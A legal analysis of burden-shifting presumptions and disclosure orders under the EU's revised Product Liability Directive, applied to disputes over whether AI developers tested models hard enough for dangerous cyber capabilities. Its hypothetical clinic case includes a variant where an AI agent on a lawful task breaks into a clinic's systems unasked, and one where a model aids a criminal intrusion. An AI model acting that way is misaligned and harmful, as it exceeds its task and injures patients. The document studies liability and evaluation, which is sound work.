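# Burden-shifting presumptions and disclosure orders in cases over technically complex AI products

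## Burdens of proof and disputes over whether an AI model was tested hard enough

Burden-shifting presumptions and disclosure orders are legal tools for cases in which one side holds most of the evidence. A disclosure order requires a party to hand over relevant evidence it holds. A burden-shifting, or rebuttable, presumption requires a court to accept one fact once a party has proved another, unless the opponent disproves the first. These tools were needed in disputes over defective goods and medical treatment long before AI. AI products increase the need, because a person harmed by the product, or a regulator overseeing its developer, usually cannot see how the developer built or tested the model. The problem is acute when the dispute is about the testing itself, particularly whether the developer tried hard enough to find a dangerous capability before release.

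### Burdens and standards of proof

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court of a fact, and the party that bears it loses if the court stays undecided. The burden of production is the lighter duty to present enough evidence for the court to consider the fact.

The difference between a burden of producing evidence and a burden of persuasion can decide a case, as it did in the US Supreme Court's *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner, claimed disability benefits for black lung disease. The evidence on the two sides was equally strong, and he won because the Department of Labor gave claimants the benefit of a tie. The Supreme Court rejected the department's rule. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs hearings before federal agencies, places the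 "burden of proof" on whoever asks for an order, and the Court read the phrase to mean the burden of persuasion. The miner therefore had to lose on the same evidence. German courts settle a tie in the same way. According to *Taking of evidence*, the European Judicial Network's official guide to national rules, each party must prove the facts that support its case, and the party with the burden loses if doubt remains once the evidence is exhausted.

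The standard of proof is how sure a court must be before it treats a fact as proved. US civil cases usually require a preponderance of the evidence, which means the fact is more likely true than not, or over 50% likely. Many continental courts say they apply a much stricter standard. *The civil standard of proof* (Schweizer, 2013) cites the leading German case, which requires a degree of certainty that "silences doubt without completely excluding it". German and Swiss scholars are reluctant to put a number on this. Those who do put it above 90%, and a few go as high as 99.8%.

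Courts may apply a lower standard of proof in practice than doctrine requires. When Schweizer asked Swiss judges and judicial clerks what threshold they applied, they named a high one. But when he compared how convinced they were of a claimant's story with whether they would grant the claim, the claimant's chance of success reached 50% when they were only 63% convinced. That is a questionnaire in one country, so it is weak evidence of how a German or French court would treat an AI case. Wright (2009), in *Proving Facts*, also thinks the contrast between the two traditions is overstated. He argues that courts in both must come to believe something about the particular event, and that a bare statistic never suffices in either. This matters for AI testing, where much of the evidence consists of success rates. If a model solves 45% of a set of break-in exercises, that does not establish a 45%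 probability that it broke into a particular system.

Wright also suggests that continental legislators and courts shift burdens more readily than American ones to make up for claimants' lack of the broad pre-trial discovery that lets American litigants demand the other side's files. He warns that if the standard of proof really is close to certainty, the defendant must meet it once the burden shifts, and a rule that nominally punishes carelessness works almost like liability without fault.

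### Inferences, presumptions and reversals

Suppose a sender proves that she correctly addressed and posted a letter, and the parties dispute whether it arrived. Under a permissible inference, the court may conclude from the posting that the letter arrived, but need not. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court must accept that it arrived unless the addressee rebuts the presumption. Under a full reversal of the burden, the addressee must prove that the letter did not arrive, and the sender need not prove even that she posted it.

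Legal systems differ on what it takes to rebut a presumption. By default in US federal courts, a presumption shifts only the burden of production (*Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*). If mail is presumed to have arrived, for example, the addressee only has to give credible evidence that it didn't, and the sender must still persuade the court that it did. A German statutory presumption is stronger, since the opponent has to prove the opposite. German courts also draw ordinary inferences from experience. If the temperature was well above freezing, a court can conclude that nobody slipped on black ice, and the other party needs only facts that cast serious doubt on that conclusion to rebut it.

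The labels "reversal" and "presumption" are not a reliable guide to how a rule works. The European Judicial Network uses the German rule on consumer sales as its example of a full reversal: if a fault appears within a year, the seller must prove that the goods were sound on delivery. Yet the statute uses the words "it is presumed", and the buyer must still show that the fault appeared within the year. It is better to ask what the claimant must prove before the rule applies, and who loses if the court remains undecided.

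The law can also split the burden of proof within a single claim. In a fault claim against a manufacturer in Germany, the injured person must prove the defect and the causal link, while the manufacturer must prove that it met its duties of organisation, instruction, monitoring after sale and hazard prevention. Pre-release testing would plausibly fall under hazard prevention, so an AI developer would have to justify its tests even without a special AI rule. The presumptions of defect and causation in the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, also matter for AI products, as does res ipsa loquitur, the common-law doctrine that lets a court infer fault from the accident itself.

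### Elicitation and under-elicitation

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A model that fails a programming task when it has one unaided attempt may pass when it can run its code, read the error and try again. Under-elicitation is testing that is too weak to reveal a capability the model has.

A model's test results can depend heavily on how many tokens, the small units of text it reads and writes, it may use on each task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this effect in *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026. It reported results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. On the same suite of cybersecurity tasks, one recent model's horizon rose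 from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 4 hours with 50 million. AISI therefore treats a score as a lower bound if performance was still improving when the test stopped.

A low score does not always mean the testing was weak, though. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with token budgets far above the usual ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, a far larger budget increase added 0.3 points. Letting a model resubmit answers to the expert questions also raised its score, by 25 points when the testers told it whether each answer was right and by 9 when they did not.

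The effect of tools is similarly uneven. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that, in a joint testing exercise on AI agents, performance on cyber tasks fell only slightly when testers removed individual programming tools, because the agents found workarounds. A broader set of tools did appear to bring out the agents' best results. A claimant who shows only that a test had a small budget or lacked a tool therefore has little more than grounds for suspicion. Someone has to run a stronger test to show that the original missed something.

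### The clinic example

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests its model on intrusion tasks (exercises in breaking into computer systems) and reports 3% success. It gave the model no tools and five attempts per task. Six months after release, an outside team tests the same model with tools and fifty attempts per task and reaches 45% success.

- In variant A, a criminal uses the model to shut down a clinic, and a patient suffers an injury.
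- In variant B, the model is working as an agent, carrying out a lawful task in many steps on its own, and breaks into the clinic's systems itself.

The developer can reply that anyone would score higher with ten times as many attempts. Suppose that both teams count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and that attempts are independent. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A 3% rate over five attempts implies a *p* of about 0.6%, which would yield about 26% over fifty attempts. This is a ceiling, because it assumes that all tasks are equally hard. If the model can solve a few tasks every time and the rest never, extra attempts add nothing. On these assumptions, and ignoring chance variation, at least 19 of the 42 points between the two scores must come from the tools or some other difference between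 the tests.

### Why outsiders struggle to prove under-elicitation

The 45% result is good evidence that the model has the capability, but much weaker evidence that the developer's testing was inadequate at the time. To show that the testing was inadequate, the claimant needs material that the developer holds.

An outside expert typically tests the public version of a model, whose safeguards may block the test requests, and a refusal can look like inability. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks and go into many products), lists what a competent evaluation team needs. This includes the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, past test results, enough computing power for long runs and re-runs, and enough time, with at least 20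 business days given as suitable for most methods. Few claimants' experts will have any of this without the developer's help. The developer may also have replaced or withdrawn the version in question by the time of a trial.

Another is the elicitation record, meaning the prompts, tools, attempts, budgets, model versions, transcripts and internal decisions that document a capability test. Published accounts include only parts of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, credits one policy for naming its techniques, among them fine-tuning (further training for the task) and automatic improvement of prompts, but notes that it omits details such as the computing power used for fine-tuning. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' reporting, and one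 entry mentions flexible token limits in cyber tests and results over five attempts in tests concerning weapons of mass destruction. The entry gives the number of attempts but not the developer's reason for stopping at five. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI and the security company Irregular in March 2026, observes that some organisations now report their test limits but that the practice is inconsistent, which leaves readers unable to tell whether a poor result reflects a weak model or a constrained test.

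It is hardest to find out what else the developer could have tried, and whether it knew. The date of the tests matters, because AISI and Irregular found that larger budgets had rarely changed cyber results until about November 2025, as earlier models tended to get stuck. A developer that used a small budget before then has a respectable defence, but one that did so in the summer of 2026 has a poor one. The cost of a single run would not excuse it either, since AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, though the total grows with the number of tasks and repeats. In the clinic example, the developer may say that the outside team's tools did not exist when it ran its own tests. Only the developer's files and staff can show whether its engineers had similar tools in-house or had already seen higher scores in an informal trial.

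Access alone may not be enough for a claimant to prove their case. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) examines invented accidents involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. It concludes that even if a cooperative defendant handed over documentation, training data and logs, an expert would still face serious difficulty in proving fault or defect, because nobody can readily trace how such a system got from its inputs to a harmful output. A dispute about elicitation is easier in one respect, since an expert with the right version of the model can repeat the test under better conditions without explaining the model's inner workings, but the same difficulty arises when the claimant has to connect the test to the injury.

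### Inadequate testing, defect and causation

Inadequate testing matters most in a fault claim, where, as Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain, the claimant must identify the standard of care and prove that the defendant's conduct fell short of it. EU product liability depends instead on whether the product is defective, meaning that it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires, however careful the producer was. In a product liability claim, poor testing is at most evidence of a defect, because a developer can test badly and still sell a safe product, for instance if its safeguards block every intrusion request, or test as well as anyone knows how and still sell a defective one.

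In variant A, the developer can argue that skill at intrusion is not a defect because security teams use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. That argument will depend largely on the safeguards. The claimant has a stronger case on defect in variant B, because people can surely expect an agent with a lawful task not to break into a clinic. But the test scores are less helpful there, because they measure whether the model can break in when a tester tells it to, and the complaint is that it did so unasked. The European Commission's code lists capabilities and propensities (what a model tends to do) as separate sources of risk. Under the code, developers' tests should match both the elicitation skills of likely misusers, which is the issue in variant A, and the tools and settings of expected use, which is the issue in variant B.

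A claimant must also prove that the failing caused the harm, which takes the most steps for a claimant in variant A who relies on inadequate testing. The patient would have to show that a stronger test would have revealed the capability, that the developer would then have delayed the release or added safeguards, that the criminal would have failed without this model, and that the shutdown caused the injury. The outside team's 45% figure supports only the first of these. If the criminal could have used a rival's model just as well, the case may fail however poor the testing was. A claimant who relies on a defect need not prove what the developer would have done after a better test, and in variant B no criminal's actions come between the model and the clinic.

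### Compensation, penalties and permission to sell

In a claim for compensation, the injured person ordinarily bears the burden of persuasion on each element. A regulator seeking a penalty has less to prove. If the law imposes a duty to test, the regulator may need to prove only that the developer breached it, not that the breach injured a patient. Where a law requires approval before release, the developer is the party making the request, because it must apply for permission to sell.

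Under *Greenwich Collieries*, the burden of proof falls on whoever seeks the order unless a statute provides otherwise. This principle roughly indicates who loses when the evidence is balanced. If experts are evenly divided over whether five attempts without tools were an adequate test, a patient who must prove inadequate testing loses on that point, as does a regulator seeking a penalty. A developer that needs permission and must prove its testing was adequate is refused.

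## Which AI harms the EU Product Liability Directive covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the EU's revised product liability law, may help a patient who would otherwise lose because the evidence is evenly balanced. Article 9 allows a court to order the developer to hand over evidence, and Article 10 requires the court to presume a defect or a causal link in certain situations. Both articles apply only to claims within the directive's scope, which is limited to certain products, claimants and kinds of harm, and to products released from 9 December 2026.

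### AI models as products and components

Article 4 lists software among products. Under recital 13, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, software is a product whether it is stored on a customer's device or runs in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A developer based outside the EU is liable on the same terms, as is any importer or authorised representative it has in the EU. Contracts cannot exclude this liability.

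An AI model inside another company's product can count as a component. If an app maker builds a general-purpose model into a symptom checker, and a defect in the model makes the app defective, a person injured as a result can claim the full amount from either the app maker or the model's manufacturer.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. Under recital 14, posting such software on an open repository does not by itself put it on the market, but supplying it for a price does, as does supplying it in exchange for personal data, for most uses of that data. It is debatable whether a company that gives away a model to win customers for its paid services can use the exemption. A manufacturer that builds exempt software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

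The directive does not cover services themselves, but the boundary is unsettled because so much software reaches people as a service. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes asking who mainly uses the software, based on who chose it, decides when it runs, enters the prompts and checks the output. Under this test, someone who asks a chatbot for advice is using a product. A patient whose hospital runs a tissue sample through a cancer-detection system is receiving a service from the hospital, but the system is still a product if the patient sues its developer. The test is harder to apply to an AI agent, which decides many of its own steps, though a person still picks it and sets its task. The institute, an independent body of European lawyers, offers the test only until the EU's Court of Justice rules on the question.

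### Who can claim, and for what harm

Only natural persons (human beings, as opposed to companies and other organisations) have a right to compensation, although an insurer that has paid the victim can take over the claim. Article 6 limits the harm to:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes; and
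- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes.

Psychological harm must affect the victim's general health and be serious enough that it could require therapy, so ordinary distress does not count. Compensation for a qualifying injury covers the resulting financial losses, such as medical bills and lost income, as well as pain and suffering where national law allows.

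The directive covers the patient's injury in both variants of the clinic example. The clinic has no claim under the directive for lost income, a ransom payment or ruined servers. If the intrusion wipes the patient's medical records, the patient can claim for any resulting injury but not for the loss of the records, because the clinic uses them professionally. If the intruder copies the records instead, the leak falls under data protection law rather than the directive.

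Under these limits, if a defective product causes a road accident, the owner of a private car can claim under the directive but the owner of a delivery van cannot. Gerhard Wagner (2026), a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, calls this absurd in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, a written statement to the Bundestag's legal affairs committee. He would have liked Germany to cover professional property too, but doubts that the directive allows this. It bars member states from giving more protection than it provides, and the Court of Justice struck down a similar French extension of the 1985 directive.

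The limits also exclude much of the harm people associate with AI. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves. For example, the directive does not cover savings that a customer loses through an investment program, even if the developer tested the program badly.

### Information and the Krone judgment

Recital 13 also makes an exception for information, which is not a product, so product liability does not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books, or to "the mere source code of software". The exception follows *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a reader's argument that a newspaper was a defective product because it printed incorrect health advice. In 2016 a regional edition of the Austrian *Kronen-Zeitung* recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain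 and mistakenly told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court treated the advice as a service and the newspaper as its medium. Because the advice concerned neither the newspaper's presentation nor its use, it was not one of the newspaper's own characteristics. The Court left open whether she could sue on another basis, such as fault.

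Wagner concludes that the same rule applies to chatbots, so he sees no liability under the new directive if one gives grossly wrong medical advice and the user falls ill. He admits that the Court's reasoning is weaker now that the directive covers some digital services, but thinks recital 13 preserves the result. He also thinks the result is right, because the concept of a defect gives courts no good way to weigh freedom of information against personality rights such as privacy and reputation.

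The European Law Institute disagrees and would confine *Krone* to information that a system merely displays. It illustrates the distinction with variations on the horseradish case. If a social media platform shows a user somebody else's post with the wrong application time, the platform, like the newspaper, is not liable under the Directive. If the platform's AI writes the recipe itself, the platform is liable as the manufacturer of a defective system. The institute would also hold the platform liable if the AI passes over several correct recipes because its training led it to favour the longest treatment time.

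The institute's argument is stronger, at least where someone suffers physical injury. Article 4 includes software without any exception for information, and a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. The e-books and media files in recital 13 hold content fixed in advance, whereas a chatbot's function is to compose answers. Wagner's concern about personality rights also carries less weight here, because Article 6 already excludes claims for harm to reputation or privacy. His position still has some force, because a court may not want to make a developer strictly liable for a sentence that a newspaper could print without that risk, and the text of recital 13 gives the court a basis for refusing.

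### Dangerous instructions and agents that act

If a user is hurt by following a chatbot's dangerous instructions, the directive covers the claim under the institute's reading but not under Wagner's. Even under the institute's reading, the user must prove causation, and the harm resulted from a human decision that the software only prompted. EU law does not define the causal link, so national courts will decide whether that decision breaks it.

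The directive much more clearly covers harm from an agent that acts by itself. Wagner's exception is for communicative content, and an agent that sends commands to a clinic's computers is not advising anyone. Recital 13 describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", which fits such an agent. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The directive therefore covers Variant B of the clinic example, in which the agent breaks in during a lawful task, on either view, provided the developer released the model late enough for the directive to apply. The patient is protected even without having used the agent, because Article 5 covers anyone whom a defective product injures.

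Whether the directive covers variant A depends on what the model did for the criminal. If it had tools and carried out the intrusion on the criminal's orders, the harm came from running software, and the directive covers the claim. If it only explained how to break in, coverage depends on which reading of *Krone* is right. Malicious code that the criminal ran separately is harder to classify. Recital 13's reference to source code helps the developer, but the institute thinks the directive could apply where a chatbot writes firmware (the basic software that runs a device) and the firmware later damages the device. That case is similar to one where a model writes an attack program.

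The directive covers the patient's claim in variant A, but the claim could still fail. Whether a product is defective depends partly on its reasonably foreseeable use, which the recitals extend to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", giving inattentive machine operators and children as examples. A break-in is very different from those examples. But if the patient proves a defect that contributed to the injury, Article 13 prevents the developer from reducing its liability by pointing to the criminal's role.

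### Start date and updates to older models

The directive applies to products "placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026". A correction of May 2026 introduced this date. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products released on the 9th under neither the old law nor the new one. The 1985 directive still applies to products released earlier, and it has no equivalent of the new disclosure rule or presumptions.

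Placing on the market means the first supply of a product in the EU in the course of business. For a hosted model that all customers use on the same servers, the natural date is the day the developer first offered it in the EU. A model already on offer on 8 December 2026 therefore initially falls outside the new rules, even if the injury happens in 2028.

An update can bring it in. Under recital 40, if an update or an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the law treats the modified product as made available when the modification takes place. Product safety rules may set their own threshold for a substantial modification. Where they don't, Article 4 has a two-part test:

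- the change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee it; and
- the change creates a new hazard, alters the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk.

A security patch would fail this test. An update that gave an existing chatbot the tools to operate other computers would probably pass, unless the developer had planned for it in its first risk assessment. The wording is slightly open to dispute because recital 40 refers to making a product "available", while the start date depends on "placing" it on the market, which means making it available for the first time. Recital 39 largely resolves this by treating a substantially modified product as a new one.

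This can put both sides of an elicitation dispute in an awkward position. Suppose the developer in the clinic example released its model in October 2026 and updated it in February 2027, before the outside team measured 45%. The patient would want to show that the update gave the model its skill at intrusion. The developer could answer that the model had the skill from the start, which would keep the case under the old law. But it would then be conceding that its own test, which measured 3%, had missed the skill.

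Under the same rule, if a company substantially modifies a model outside the original developer's control, for example by training it further, and then supplies it to others, that company is liable as the manufacturer of the modified version.

### National laws and the first cases

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass laws implementing the directive. The Bundestag passed Germany's on 8 October, and it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an article by an Austrian software developer. Austria is running late. Its justice ministry's draft reached parliament on 23 October and consultation closed on 12 November, but parliament's website still showed no government bill on 4 December.

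The delay could affect claims, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. Until Austria legislates, a person suing a developer there has to rely on the country's 1988 product liability act, which courts must read in line with the directive as far as the act's wording allows.

As of 5 December 2026, no court has applied the new rules because no product yet falls under them. The first judgments can come only after a covered product is released, someone is injured and a lawsuit is filed. Member states must publish final judgments from their appeal and supreme courts, and the Commission must collect them in a public database, so any rulings on chatbots should be easy to find.

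### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

People whose losses fall outside the directive can still sue under national law, usually by proving fault. The European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022) was meant to make those claims easier. Cristina Frattone describes its two main tools in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). It would have let courts order disclosure of technical documentation once a claimant showed that the claim was plausible, even before the claimant filed suit. Claimants who proved the other elements of their case, including fault, would also have benefited from a rebuttable presumption of causation.

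The proposal would have given the clinic less than this suggests. Disclosure was available only for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, defines largely by intended use. A general-purpose model does not qualify just because it is good at intrusion. The presumption applied to other systems too, but only where proving causation was excessively difficult, and the clinic would still have had to prove that the developer's testing was careless. The proposal also excluded harm caused by a human decision when the AI had only supplied information or a recommendation. That exclusion would probably have covered harm caused by a criminal who followed a model's instructions, so the proposal would not have settled the problem that *Krone* creates.

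In February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", Euronews (2025) reported. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the proposal would have led to fragmented rules across the member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). The announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Frattone thinks that American opposition may have contributed to the withdrawal, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The Commission approved the withdrawal in July 2025 and published it that October, according to the Council of the European Union's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025).

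Wagner thinks the Commission was right to drop the proposed AI Liability Directive. Frattone considers the proposal flawed but useful, and expects its withdrawal to hurt victims more than businesses. The Commission promised to consider another approach, but in June 2026 the European Law Institute still found no harmonised EU scheme for negligently caused injury. The institute had proposed EU-wide liability for breaches of product safety law, but the legislators did not take that up.

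Companies, people with purely financial losses and victims of discrimination or privacy violations therefore depend mostly on national rules of proof. How much this disadvantages them varies by country. Germany's fault-based product liability already eases the claimant's burden of proof, and it has covered commercial property since the 1968 fowl plague case that established it. A German clinic with ruined servers would have a reasonable route to compensation. A clinic that had only lost income would find it much harder, because German tort law generally requires injury to a protected interest such as health or property.

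## Court orders to disclose how a model was tested

A patient who can sue under the directive can use Article 9 to ask the court to make the developer hand over evidence. The clinic with ruined servers relies on the same fault in the same model, but if it sues in Germany under general tort law, it apparently cannot use the matching German provision. Wagner finds gaps like this absurd. German law already gives disclosure rights to patent owners, cartel victims and investors, but not to someone badly hurt in a road accident, and he wants a single rule for all civil cases.

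### What the claimant must show

To obtain disclosure under Article 9 of the EU product liability directive, a claimant must have a compensation claim before a court and present "facts and evidence sufficient to support the plausibility of the claim". The directive does not define plausibility. The explanatory notes to the German federal government's bill to implement the directive, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), use a test from cartel cases. A claimant will normally meet it by setting out every element of the claim coherently and pointing to concrete signs that give the claim some probability. This standard is far lower than the near-certainty that German courts say they require at judgment.

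In variant B of the clinic example, the patient could probably meet this test with medical records, the clinic's server logs showing the agent's commands, and the outside team's 45% result. In variant A, the 45% result shows that the model could have helped the criminal, but many other models could have too. The patient therefore also needs evidence that connects the criminal to this particular model, such as a chat history the police have seized.

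The evidence must also be relevant. Product liability does not depend on care, so the developer can reasonably argue that the quality of its testing has no bearing on whether the model was defective. The patient can answer that test records are also evidence about the product. Transcripts show what the model could do at release, and tests of safeguards show how easily a user could bypass them. The records are also relevant to a defence in Article 11 that excuses a manufacturer if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That defence would be very hard to establish if an internal trial had produced a score of 40% before release. Disclosure of emails about the launch timetable is harder to justify in a product liability claim. The emails would matter more in a fault claim, where carelessness is the issue.

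Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. If the agent in variant B is an app built on another company's model, the app maker may hold the agent's activity logs but is unlikely to have the elicitation record. A patient who wants that record should therefore sue the model's developer as well as the app maker.

The court must then limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, taking account of everyone's legitimate interests, including those of third parties. According to Recital 42, one purpose of this limit is to avoid "non-specific searches" for irrelevant information. A request for all safety testing of all models would fail, but a request for intrusion tests of one model over a few months has a good chance of succeeding.

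The court can require the developer to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. Recital 42 mentions digital products as a reason for this power. Without it, a developer in an elicitation dispute could comply with a disclosure order by delivering thousands of raw log files in a format that only its own software can read.

A defendant can also obtain relevant material from the claimant if it shows that it needs evidence to counter the claim. The developer in the clinic example would want the outside team's prompts and tools, and any failed runs that the team left out of its 45% figure. But if the team is independent of the patient, those records may not be at the patient's disposal.

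### What the directive leaves to national law

Recital 43 lists matters that the directive does not regulate: disclosure before trial, how specific a request must be, disclosure by third parties, actions that seek only a declaration, and sanctions for refusing to disclose. The directive does attach one consequence to a refusal, a presumption that the product is defective, and national law determines whether there are others.

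Germany's bill does not provide for disclosure before the claimant sues. France has a general rule that lets a judge order investigative measures before a lawsuit if there is a legitimate reason to secure evidence. Wagner sees little need for such a rule in Germany, because he expects the threat of a court order to persuade some manufacturers to show their evidence early, if only to deter people with hopeless claims. That may be right for a broken machine part, but it is less convincing for AI, because a patient may need to spend heavily on outside testing to find out whether a claim is plausible.

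A more serious dispute concerns how specifically a claimant must identify the documents requested. In *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce (DIHK) asked the legislature to apply section 142 of the code of civil procedure, which lets a court order production of documents that a party has referred to. Recital 43 leaves room for such a requirement. But a patient cannot refer to an informal trial that nobody outside the company knows about. If courts demanded the title or date of each document, the rule would be least useful against developers that had published little. EU law also forbids procedural rules that make it excessively difficult to exercise an EU right. Letting claimants request defined categories of documents, such as records of every intrusion test of one model version between two dates,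 seems a workable compromise.

Third parties such as outside evaluators, cloud providers and regulators may hold some of the best evidence, but Germany's bill allows disclosure orders only against the parties to the case. Wagner thinks it would have been natural to include product safety authorities, to which manufacturers must report problems, but doubts that the directive lets member states do so.

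Many of these third parties are in the United States, where section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code allows a federal district court, at its discretion, to order a person in its district to produce documents for use in a foreign court. In *Intel v. Advanced Micro Devices* (2004), the Supreme Court explained that the need for a US order is usually weaker when its target is a party to the foreign case, because the foreign court can order disclosure itself. A European patient would therefore have a better argument for an order against an American testing contractor than against the developer.

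### Summaries, new tests and access to the model

Under recital 42, evidence includes documents that the defendant has to create "by compiling or classifying the available evidence". The idea comes from cartel law. In *PACCAR* (C-163/21, 2022), truck buyers had sued manufacturers in a Barcelona court over a price cartel that ran from 1997 to 2011. To work out how much the cartel had cost them, the buyers wanted lists of truck models with prices, sorted by year and technical features. The manufacturers objected that they would have to create new documents.

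The Court of Justice ruled that a court may order a party to disclose new documents, made by compiling or classifying information, knowledge or data in its possession. The Court reasoned that a claimant who could demand only existing documents might receive a mass of raw material and still be unable to prove the claim. But the national court must strictly check relevance, necessity and proportionality, including the cost and work involved. The German government cites the judgment and recital 42 for its view that the German provision covers newly made documents.

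This rule clearly covers a summary of old tests. A court could order the developer to produce a table listing the model version, tools, token limit and result for every attempt at every task. It could probably also order the developer to rescore its saved transcripts under the outside team's rules, since that classifies data the developer already has. It is less clear whether a court could order a written explanation of why the developer's engineers stopped at five attempts. *PACCAR* mentions a party's "knowledge", which might include their reasons, but recital 42 refers only to available evidence. The patient may do better to call the engineers as witnesses.

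Article 9 alone probably does not require a developer to run new elicitation tests. Such an order would go further than *PACCAR*, because the developer has no result to compile until somebody runs the test. The patient could reply that the developer has the model and that running it only extracts information already inside. But the same reasoning would require a car manufacturer with a spare car to crash it on request, and neither the judgment nor the recital suggests such a duty.

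Access to the model is more promising, because a stored model already exists and is at the developer's disposal. Article 9 does not define evidence, but the cartel damages directive interpreted in *PACCAR* defines it broadly to include objects containing information, which would cover a model file. National law may also provide access. Section 144 of the German code of civil procedure allows a court to order an inspection or an expert examination and to require a party to produce the object. American rules are clearer still. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a party to request to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" items in the other side's control.

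A court need not give the patient a copy of the model, which would be among the developer's most valuable assets. A neutral expert could instead test it on the developer's computers. Fifty attempts at each of 100 intrusion tasks would take 5,000 runs. AISI reported an average cost of about $10 for runs of up to 50 million tokens, so the computing would cost roughly $50,000. That is a lot in a case over a minor injury but modest in one over a death or permanent disability. The expert could lower the cost by starting with a tenth of the attempts and stopping if the answer was clear.

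Such access is useful only if the model version from the time of the injury still exists and the expert can run it with its original safeguards. The patient should therefore ask at the start of the lawsuit for that version to be preserved, before arguing about who may test it.

### A disclosure request in the clinic example

Suppose the developer released the model in January 2027, so the directive applies. The patient could word the request as follows, leaving out item 8 in variant A and item 7 in variant B.

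| Item | What the patient requests | What it could show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test report | The report behind the 3% score, with the task list and scoring rules | Whether the two teams measured the same thing | The developer may want to keep its tasks secret for future tests |
| 2. Test settings | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and token limits for each run | Whether the settings held the score down | Prompts and tools may be trade secrets |
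| 3. Results by attempt | A table of all five attempts at every task | How much more attempts alone would have added | The developer has to compile the table |
| 4. Other intrusion tests | Formal, informal and abandoned tests of this version or its immediate predecessor, up to the date of injury | Whether the developer had already seen higher scores | The court may consider the request too broad |
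| 5. Available tools | A list of the tools that staff were using with the model for hacking or programming tasks at release | Whether a stronger test was possible at the time | Trade secrets |
| 6. Decision papers | Documents recording why the developer used five attempts and no tools, and who accepted the result | Whether staff knew the test was weak | Legal privilege, and doubtful relevance in a claim based on a defect |
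| 7. Misuse (variant A) | Tests of how often safeguards blocked intrusion requests, and the logs of the criminal's account | What the model did for the criminal and whether safeguards should have stopped it | Personal data and a possible police investigation |
| 8. Agent's actions (variant B) | The log of the task that led to the break-in, and tests for unrequested break-ins | Whether the agent acted unasked and had done so before | Confidential data of the customer who set the task |
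| 9. Model access | A neutral expert's access to the released version, with and without safeguards | What a stronger test finds | Article 9 may not extend to new testing |

Items 1 to 3 should come first, because they are narrow and directly concern a figure the developer reported. The ceiling of about 26% for fifty attempts assumes that the tasks are equally hard, and the table in item 3 would show how much their difficulty varied. If the model solved the same few tasks on every attempt and no others, the missing tools would be a more likely cause of the gap between 3% and 45%. If it solved each of those tasks only once in five attempts, luck played a larger part.

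Item 4 is the most valuable request and the easiest to challenge. The patient can strengthen it by giving a reason to think such tests exist, such as a published report that mentions preliminary runs or an employee's public remark about the model's hacking skills. The patient could also ask for a list of tests, with dates and scores, before asking for any transcripts. In variant A, item 4 supports the argument that the developer should have expected misuse. It is weaker evidence in variant B, where the model broke in without being asked, and the activity log in item 8 matters more than all the capability scores.

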